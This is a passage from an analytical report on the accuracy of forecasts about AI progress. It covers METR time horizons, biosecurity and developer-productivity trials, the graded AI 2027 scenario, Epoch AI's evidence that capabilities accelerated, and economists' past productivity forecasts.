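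The other short-range forecast concerns the time horizon, a measure of AI capability from METR, which tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled human would need. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that models would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

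The public's forecast had therefore proved wrong before the survey closed. The experts' median will be right only if no other model's horizon exceeds Mythos's by more than 18 minutes before the end of the year. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that METR's horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, the horizon would reach between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

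In the same survey, the median superforecaster expected a model to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Superforecasters had expected slower AI progress than experts in the 2022 tournament. On most of the panel's earlier questions the two groups gave similar forecasts, and where they differed, experts usually expected more progress. The reversal may mean that superforecasters had learned more from their mistakes. They had also raised their estimates of AI's overall importance more than experts had. The Institute twice asked panelists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade and 8 a technology of the century. Over nine months, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

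The panel's medians also don't show how much its members disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. If those forecasters turn out to be consistently more accurate, the panel will have included better forecasts than its published median.

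### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

A study of biological risk produced an even quicker surprise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters predicted when AI would reach various abilities. Most thought AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting experiments, until after 2030. By April 2025, the Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that o3 could already match a group of top virologists.

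The error affected the participants' own estimates of risk. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%, but at 1.5%, five times as high, if AI matched the best team. The experts thought AI was years away from matching the best team, when it was months away at most.

Within a year, a trial with real laboratory work surprised forecasters in the opposite direction. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices materials and eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

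| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Those percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit from language models. But if the true success rate with them had been 27%, about 20 people would have succeeded instead of four. Active Site's researchers had been even more optimistic, assuming success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% when they calculated how many participants they needed, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They also measured how far people got through each task, and found effects of language models that didn't show up in the pass-or-fail count.

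Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, even though they knew the most about laboratory work. They misjudged beginners as well as language models, overestimating almost fivefold how well novices would do without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is to learn. But there were only 17 virologists, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

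After learning the results, most forecasters lowered their predictions for future trials. Their median forecast for the group with language models was 7% for a repeat in 2026 and 11% for a repeat in 2030. They had moved almost all the way to the latest result, much as the AI Digest's respondents had raised their forecasts too far after o3.

### AI tools for programmers

Experts made a similar mistake about software development. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a trial for METR with 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between February and June 2025 they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models. Becker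 and colleagues explained the design to 34 economics experts and 54 machine learning experts and asked them to predict the result.

| Who estimated | Change in time taken when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts | −39% |
| Machine learning experts | −38% |
| The developers, before their tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The measured slowdown has a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, so it is only just statistically distinguishable from no effect. But neither group of experts gave a forecast near that interval. They may not have tried very hard. Becker and colleagues paid most of them up to $50 for accuracy, but an error of 0.1 in the ratio of the two times reduced the payment by only 50 cents.

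The experts' forecasts were reasonable given earlier research. Previous experiments had found that AI sped up coding by 56% and 21%, but they used set tasks, one of which was to write a very basic web server. The developers in Becker and colleagues' study worked on projects that averaged more than a million lines of code, knew them very well and had to meet high quality standards. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The experts apparently gave too little weight to these differences, since they knew about the projects and the developers' experience.

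The developers were also good at judging which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6, with or without AI. They misjudged only the effect of AI, and still misjudged it after using AI for months.

It is harder to establish whether the experts were wrong or just early. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial, with newer tools, of 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval −38% to +9%) and the new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero effect.

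METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. The results therefore probably leave out the people and tasks that AI helps most. Even so, a speedup in 2026 doesn't make the experts' prediction right, because it was about early 2025.

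METR has since turned to other methods. In a May 2026 questionnaire, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools increased their speed and the value of their work, but warned that respondents struggle to answer such questions accurately. In the first trial, developers thought AI had reduced the time they needed by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%.

### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Its writers include the essayist Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters who had missed the jump on MATH. In the scenario, AI systems fully automate programming early in 2027 and reach superintelligence, far beyond human ability, within the year. Anyone can check the early stages because the scenario includes dates and numbers.

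The AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario, *AI 2027*, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It calculated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, so a score of 50% means half as fast. The overall score was about 65%, but individual results varied widely.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
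| Leading company's value reached $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall score depends on how the results are combined. The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which Lifland and his co-writers thought mattered less. Their verdict on time horizons also depends on correcting an error in the graph they had published. METR's 80% horizon rose at 104% of the pace of their model's central path but only 66% of the pace shown in that graph.

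They also scored low on how much AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. They had lowered their estimate of the early-2025 speedup, so their new estimates for the end of 2025 were about the same as their original ones for the start of the scenario.

The forecasters have since explained that 2027 was only the single most likely year for such AI when they published the scenario, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore thought progress would probably be slower than in the scenario, so a slower pace doesn't mean they were badly calibrated.

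Over 2025 they moved their expected dates later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had improved at programming faster than he expected. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that real events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed.

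By November they had changed their minds sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speedup. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the acceleration caused by AI five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They called it "very unexpected" and now think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of that below 50%, and thinks forecasters could have revised their forecasts months earlier based on what the companies were saying.

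If METR's estimate is right, the people best known for predicting that AI would accelerate its own development did not foresee the acceleration three months before they announced it. The estimate relies on outsiders' judgment of a single company, has a wide margin of error, and is too recent for anyone to have checked it against later data.

### Do one-year forecasts do better than three-year ones?

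Comparing the AI Digest survey with the 2022 tournament suggests that recent forecasts have been closer. The Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants, who forecast two or more years ahead, underestimated the MATH and MMLU scores. The AI Digest's respondents forecast one year ahead, and their median was close on most benchmarks. But the two groups were different people forecasting different tests, and only the AI Digest's respondents had seen ChatGPT.

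Other one-year forecasts have failed. Forecasters in Steinhardt's first contest missed badly on MATH with a lead time of only about ten months. GPT-5.2 passed the expert panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro a year before the forecast's target date. The annual *State of AI Report* also includes predictions for the following year and its own grades for past ones. According to the State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026), 31 of the 59 predictions in the 2018 to 2024 editions came true, as did two of the ten from 2025, with another five partly right. The report's editors mostly choose unlikely events but don't state probabilities, so nobody can tell whether 31 is more than they should have expected.

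Misjudging a growth rate causes a smaller error when a forecast looks less far ahead. If a quantity doubles every four months and a forecaster expects it to double every seven months, it will be about 2.4 times the forecast after one year and about 14 times after three years.

A shorter forecast is less likely to be upset by a sudden jump because there is less time for one to happen. If there is a 30% chance of a jump in any one year, a one-year forecast will avoid one 70% of the time and a three-year forecast only 34% of the time. The one-year forecaster will have a better record without being any better at predicting jumps. Many of the AI Digest's forecasters were lucky in this way because they answered just after o3's jump on FrontierMath. Those who answered before it, only a few weeks earlier, were about 30% too low.

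### Are benchmarks easier to forecast than real-world effects?

Epoch AI concluded from the AI Digest survey that benchmarks are easier to forecast than real-world effects, and suggested this was because forecasters have less good data on real-world effects to extrapolate. The survey gives this some support, since an average of 81% of forecasters' ranges contained the result for the five benchmarks, compared with 73% for public concern and 58% for revenue. The trials with novices and programmers are also consistent with it, as forecasters overestimated novices' success rate with language models fivefold and got the direction of the effect on programmers wrong.

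The evidence from other groups is more mixed. Virologists and biosecurity experts were off by years in their forecasts of AI performance on a written test, and the expert panel underestimated AI's scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. *AI 2027* was close on revenue but well off on SWE-bench. Extrapolating the right series seems to matter as much as whether that series is a benchmark.

Part of the difference comes from what is being forecast. Scores on four of the AI Digest's five benchmarks can't exceed 100%, which limits how far forecasts can overshoot, while revenue has no ceiling. The results of a trial of AI's usefulness also depend on people, who may use the tools badly, check their work carefully or give up. An expert who correctly predicts a model's test scores can still be wrong about how people will use it.

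Forecasters also tend to treat benchmark results as if they were real-world effects. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that this is happening with time horizons. He compares METR's measure with OpenAI's data on the tasks that AI completes inside the company. At 80% success, the length of those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart implied. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier.

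Naam relies on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not published data as detailed, while METR's estimate of faster progress is about Anthropic. The companies may differ, or the length of tasks AI can complete may not track the pace of research, since a company could speed up its research a lot by giving AI many short tasks.

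## Did AI progress leave its trend, or did forecasters discount a fast trend?

Forecasters either missed a break in AI progress or doubted a fast trend they could already see, depending on whether they answered before or after the trend changed. Most of the evidence on when it changed comes from Epoch AI and METR.

### The change in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Epoch AI scored 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the record score over time. In the best fit, the lines met on April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

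The fit used only 17 record scores, so Epoch AI repeated it on random resamples of the data. The 90% interval was 1.3 to 3.1 for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. Two lines fitted better than one in 80% to 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the test penalised the extra complexity. These results are good evidence that progress sped up, but they leave the date uncertain.

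Part of the contrast comes from a slow year between March 2023 and April 2024, when the record rose only from 125.8 (GPT-4) to 127.3 (GPT-4 Turbo), after rising about seven points the previous year. The interval for GPT-4's score is 115 to 133, so measurement error may explain part of the slowdown.

A forecaster extending the old trend from April 2024 would have expected a record score of about 141 in November 2025. OpenAI's o1 passed that level in December 2024, and by November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154. Nobody made this forecast, because Epoch AI calculated the earlier scores afterwards.

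Epoch AI links the speed-up to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and to heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding correct results. The best fit puts the speed-up in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. This gap is probably there because the fit requires the two trend lines to meet. If scores jumped in September and then grew faster, the best-fitting pair of connected lines would bend before the jump.

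Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports this explanation. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of AI ability and checked how well each predicted later data. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump in 2024, followed by a trend two to three times as fast. On the index, Epoch AI finds that the record has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

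Several curves that bend upward fit the data almost as well, so we can't tell from the data whether growth since 2024 has been steady or has kept accelerating. Epoch AI has also acknowledged that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code without external tools, and companies have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. An acceleration would also be hard to detect because there was only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can easily use reinforcement learning. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

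*General capability*, an essay on a forecasting forum, raises a more basic objection by comparing the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Modelling assumptions determine how far apart the index's scores are, so growth of 15 points a year instead of 8 doesn't mean that anything in the world is moving twice as fast. This is a good reason to look for the same change in a measure with a natural unit, such as METR's time horizon, which is in hours. Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up there, of 40%, starting in October 2024.

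### From one hour to twelve

METR originally estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2024. After revising its method in January 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. Over one year, time horizons would grow about 3.3-fold at the first rate and about 17-fold at the second.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on February 24, 2025, had a time horizon of 60 minutes at 50% success. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, 11.4 months later. A forecaster could have predicted the record at that date with this formula:

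forecast = 60 minutes × 2^(11.4 ÷ doubling time in months)

A seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of 3.1 hours, and a four-month doubling time gives 7.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a doubling time of 3.2 months. The seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of 3.9. Assuming four months instead would have raised the forecast by a factor of 2.3, but the measured horizon would still have been 1.7 times the forecast.

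That last gap could easily be measurement error. In the METR data that Epoch AI used, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4 hours. Estimates of long horizons depend on a small number of long tasks. Even after the January revision, only 31 tasks take a person at least eight hours, up from 14, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Looking only at record results also favors lucky measurements. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in the same month as Claude Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of about six and a half hours, a little below the forecast based on a four-month doubling time. The example is strong evidence against a seven-month doubling time, but weak evidence that the true doubling time was closer to three months than four.

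In February 2025, forecasters had good reason to assume a seven-month doubling time. If Epoch AI's date is right, the trend had changed only four months earlier, and few models had come out since. There was much less reason to assume it by April 2026, when the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied a seven-month doubling time. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox sees a fast trend in METR's chart and an even faster one that began during 2024, and advises policymakers to watch the slope rather than the latest estimate.

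### Why one benchmark can jump while the index rises steadily

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the top FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 25%, but Epoch AI's index hardly showed the jump. The index gives o1 a score of 142.3 and o3, released four months later, 146.8. That gain of 4.5 points is slightly below the 5 or so that the trend since April 2024 would have given. If o3 is dated from its announcement, the gain came within days, but it was still equal to only three or four months of progress at the trend rate.

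Part of the explanation is the way test scores relate to ability. Epoch AI uses this formula for mathematics questions:

chance of solving a question = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose a is 1, all the test's questions are equally difficult, and ability rises by the same amount from one measurement to the next.

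| Ability | Score on an old test (difficulty 1.5) | Score on a new test (difficulty 7.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 82% | 1% |
| 4.5 | 95% | 5% |
| 6.0 | 99% | 18% |
| 7.5 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 9.0 | 99.9% | 82% |

Ability never speeds up, but a forecaster who watches only the new test sees two scores near zero and then gains of 13, 32 and 32 points, while one who watches only the old test sees progress stall. Epoch AI says benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, and its index links successive benchmarks so that the trend continues past each one's ceiling.

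The formula also shows how much of a jump in scores the shape of the curve can explain. If ability rises steadily, the logarithm of the odds, ln(score ÷ (1 − score)), should rise steadily too. On FrontierMath it rose by 2.8 with o3 and by 0.7 in the following year, as the best score reached 40.7%. On MATH it rose by 2.6 with Minerva and by 0.8 in the following year. This ignores differences in difficulty within each test, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that o3 and Minerva made real jumps on those tests.

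The index could stay smooth anyway because it covers many subjects. Minerva's extra mathematical training probably did little to raise its scores on other tests. A forecaster asked about a single benchmark therefore has to allow for jumps that someone forecasting the index can mostly ignore.

Progress slowed after each jump, which helps to explain why forecasters who answered the AI Digest survey just after o3's announcement overestimated how well AI would do on FrontierMath. They may have mistaken a jump for the start of a faster trend.

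### Which error did forecasters make?

The speed-up in 2024 can't explain the failures in Steinhardt's first contest, because those results came in June 2022, before the earliest date in Epoch AI's interval. The table groups the main forecasts that were too low according to what forecasters could have known when they answered.

| Forecast | What forecasters could have known | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
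| MATH, made in August 2021 | A best score of 6.9%, with few attempts | Missed a jump |
| MATH, superforecasters' first answers in 2022 | Minerva had already reached 50.3% | Discounted visible progress |
| MMLU, Hypermind's second round | Combining two existing methods would probably beat the median forecast | Discounted visible progress |
| FrontierMath, made before o3's announcement | A best score of 2% | Missed a jump |
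| AI companies' revenue in 2025 | The companies were growing at different rates | Unclear |
| Time horizon at the end of 2026 | Recent doubling times of about four months | Discounted a fast trend |

In more of these cases, forecasters erred by discounting a fast trend than by missing a break in it. In the 2022 tournament, the participants' median forecast also did no better than trend extrapolation across all subjects. But some of their forecasts for 2024 came due around the time the trend changed, so part of their error may come from a break they could not have foreseen.

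Revenue is hard to classify as on or off trend because the combined total can accelerate even if no single company's growth does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total kept rising.

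Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue is 11, then 45, then 222.5, so it grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second. Extrapolating the total would miss this acceleration, but extrapolating each company separately would predict it exactly. The AI Digest's respondents, many of whom extrapolated the total, would probably have done better with separate extrapolations. Todd thought it was too early to tell whether AI as a whole was accelerating, partly because nobody knew if Anthropic could keep growing tenfold a year.

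Forecasters also overestimated some scores, including on SWE-bench Verified. Extrapolating a fast trend makes overestimates more likely, especially when a benchmark is close to its ceiling or has faulty questions.

### How rare are jumps in technology?

AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, has also studied how often technologies jumped ahead of their past trends. In 2020 it published results for nearly 40 trends, including building heights, bridge spans and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the previous trend would have taken to reach the same level. Ten jumps each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, including the first nuclear weapons, which represented thousands of years of progress in explosives.

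Ten events would be about one for every 400 years of a trend if each trend had covered only a century. That may overstate how often jumps happen, because AI Impacts looked at many of the trends after people suggested that they contained a jump. But it also found many smaller jumps, and the right base rate depends on how large a jump has to be to matter.

By this measure the 2024 jump in AI was small. When o1 came out, its index score was about 9 points above the old trend line, or roughly 13 months of progress at the earlier rate. That much progress can still matter a great deal because companies and governments plan only a few years ahead. AI Impacts also found that sharp changes in the rate of progress often came with discontinuities, as seems to have happened with reasoning models. A jump therefore gives forecasters some reason to suspect that a faster trend will follow, even though that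 didn't happen on MATH or FrontierMath.

### Would forecasters expect six years of progress in two?

A much larger break would come if AI systems took over AI research and greatly sped it up. In a small pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about this. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least the factor it grew in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

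Effective compute combines spending on computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to reach the same performance, effective compute has risen fourfold. Because growth compounds, the question's threshold is high. If effective compute had grown tenfold a year for six years, it would have risen a millionfold, and matching that in two years would require growth of a thousandfold a year.

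| Median probability of six years' growth in two | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Without any condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The condition more than doubled the superforecasters' median but barely changed the experts'. The experts may already have expected AI to reach that level, or thought it wouldn't make much difference. With eight people, one or two unusual answers could also explain the result. Neither group thought AI passing human performance on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would be informative, because many expected that to happen by 2027.

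Experts thought the acceleration would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The groups disagreed most about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy consumption doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

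METR warns that the sample is small and that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. It chose the experts for research experience or experience in forecasting AI, so they were not typical AI researchers. The forecasts are the views of a few well-informed people in 2025, and nobody can score them until 2029 unless the acceleration comes sooner.

### Is progress speeding up again?

In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. The strongest evidence since then for acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which led the AI Futures Project to move its forecast dates earlier.

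METR's staff spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their main measurement, that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's version of the Epoch index (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall comparison period began in March 2024, close to Epoch AI's date for the earlier speed-up. If both findings are right, Anthropic's progress has sped up a second time.

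The estimate depends on which models are included. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that the rate had not changed apart from one step at Claude Mythos. The case for a lasting acceleration rested on unreleased models. When METR included models from every developer, the speed-up fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other choices in the analysis gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggested that the index might have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

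Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look like an acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster.

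If the acceleration is real, informed outsiders underestimated it. thezvi writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. McCandlish said Anthropic began arranging the assessment earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. People inside the company had information that outside forecasters lacked, as did the forecaster who knew GPT-4's score early.

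Evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Gains this large can occur as a score passes through the middle of its range, even if AI progress isn't accelerating, and staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. On OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, the record has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only a little faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

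On November 20, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests of public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. An acceleration in coding could therefore have less effect on AI research than the index would lead us to expect, if people still have to choose what to work on.

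Public scores should help to show within about a year whether the whole field is accelerating. At the current rate, the top score on Epoch AI's index will rise by about 14 points in the next twelve months. If every company sped up as much as METR thinks Anthropic has, it would rise by about 27. The 90% interval for a leading model's score is usually five to eight points wide, so the index should be precise enough to tell the two rates apart.

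## Do economists foresee economic change that comes from technology?

New technology changes an economy mainly by raising productivity, which is output per hour of work. Small differences in productivity growth compound into large differences over time. The Philadelphia Fed's panel has forecast average US productivity growth over the following ten years since the early 1990s, so its forecasts span the whole internet boom. Kishor's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* compares those forecasts with actual growth.

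| When the panel made the forecast | Forecast growth over the next ten years | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1998 | 1.5% a year | 2.1% to 2.7% a year |
| 2004 | 2.5% a year | 1.3% a year |
| February 2023 | 1.3% a year | Not yet known |
| Early 2026 | 1.8% a year | Not yet known |

Output per hour rises by 16% in a decade if it grows 1.5% a year, and by 23% to 31% if it grows 2.1% to 2.7% a year. The information technology boom was well under way by 1995, but the panel didn't change its forecast until 2000. By 2004 it expected growth of 2.5% a year, just before growth slowed to roughly half that.

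A forecaster who predicted 1.5% every year would have made the same error as the panel in the 1990s and been within 0.2 percentage points of the correct figure in 2004, so the panel made its record worse by revising its forecast. Kishor concludes that these forecasters follow the recent past closely and miss turning points, though the evidence comes from a single boom, with one upturn and one downturn.

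### What economists could see in 1997

The published data gave the panel little reason to expect a boom. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics put productivity growth over the previous ten years at 0.7% a year, and its first estimate for 1996 was 0.8%. Later revisions raised the 1996 figure to 2.7%.

Kishor attributes the change to better data on hours worked, a 1999 overhaul of the national accounts, and a decision to count software as investment. Statisticians had treated firms' software purchases as a cost of production, which does not add to GDP. Treating them as investment, which does, raised measured output most in the years when firms spent heavily on software.

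The panel's 1.5% forecast was optimistic given the figures available. It missed by 0.6 to 1.2 points, while extrapolating the published 0.7% would have missed by 1.4 to 2. Part of the panel's error also came from a change in what statisticians measured, which no forecaster could be expected to predict. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for Congress, was in the same position, and raised its ten-year projection from 1.15% in 1997 to 2.7% in 2001, after it received revised data.

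Some industries showed clearer signs. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that productivity in manufacturing industries that used computers heavily grew by 5.7% a year from 1990 to 1996, compared with 2.8% before 1973. In the rest of manufacturing, growth slowed from 3.1% to 2.6%. The comparison groups industries by how much they invested in computers, so it doesn't just pick out the fastest-growing ones in hindsight. But manufacturing is only part of the economy, and an economist would still have had to guess that productivity growth would also speed up in offices and shops.

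Researchers at first considered information technology relatively unimportant to US productivity growth and recognised its role only after the investment boom of the late 1990s, according to *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2008). By May 2000, Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000), in *Raising the Speed Limit*, had reported that output was growing nearly two percentage points faster than in the early 1990s, and they credited information technology with the acceleration in productivity. The published version of that paper refers readers to Robert Gordon's often-cited rebuttal of the idea that computers had created a "new economy".

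The end of the boom also surprised specialists. In slides from January 2007, Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007) said there was little evidence that the old productivity slowdown would return. They had trimmed their projection of productivity growth only from 2.6% to 2.5%. Other forecasters they listed expected between 1.8% and 2.5%, over periods from three to 30 years. The longest of those periods have not ended, but the ten-year projections, 1.9% from the Social Security Administration and 2.1% from the CBO, look too high compared with the 1.3% that Kishor gives for the decade after 2004.

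Revisions cut average productivity growth over the latest three years to 1.2%, less than in the long slump of 1973 to 1995. Baker wrote in *Premptive Strike Productivity Slowdown Gets Real* that evidence kept mounting that the upturn was over. A newspaper had reported the same release under the headline "Productivity Up".

### Productivity forecasts since ChatGPT

In February 2023, in its first survey after the release of ChatGPT, the panel lowered its forecast of productivity growth over the next ten years to 1.3% a year. The forecast began to rise a year later and reached 1.8% in early 2026. If the new forecast is right, output per hour will be about 5% higher after ten years than the 2023 forecast implied. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the panel's 37 members also raised their forecast of GDP growth in 2026 by 0.7 points, to 2.5%.

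Kishor also checks whether the productivity forecasts fit the panel's other forecasts. In standard theory, faster productivity growth makes investment more profitable and so raises real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Before 2010, however, the panel's forecasts of productivity growth and real rates were negatively correlated, at −0.54. Since 2011 the correlation has been 0.61, and the recent rise in expected productivity growth came with a rise in expected real rates from about 1.0% to 1.7%. Forecasters now seem to expect faster productivity growth to raise real rates, which they apparently didn't during the internet boom.

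Measured productivity is already growing faster than the panel's ten-year forecast. It rose 2.9% over the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from the investment firm GSFM. GSFM doubts that AI is making many workers more productive. It points out that output kept growing in 2025 while employment hardly did, but productivity growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours worked, so this doesn't explain how firms produced more with about the same number of people. GSFM's stronger point is that much of the recent growth came from investment in AI, which needs little labour. Growth from using AI systems would last longer than growth from building them, which could stop when the spending does.

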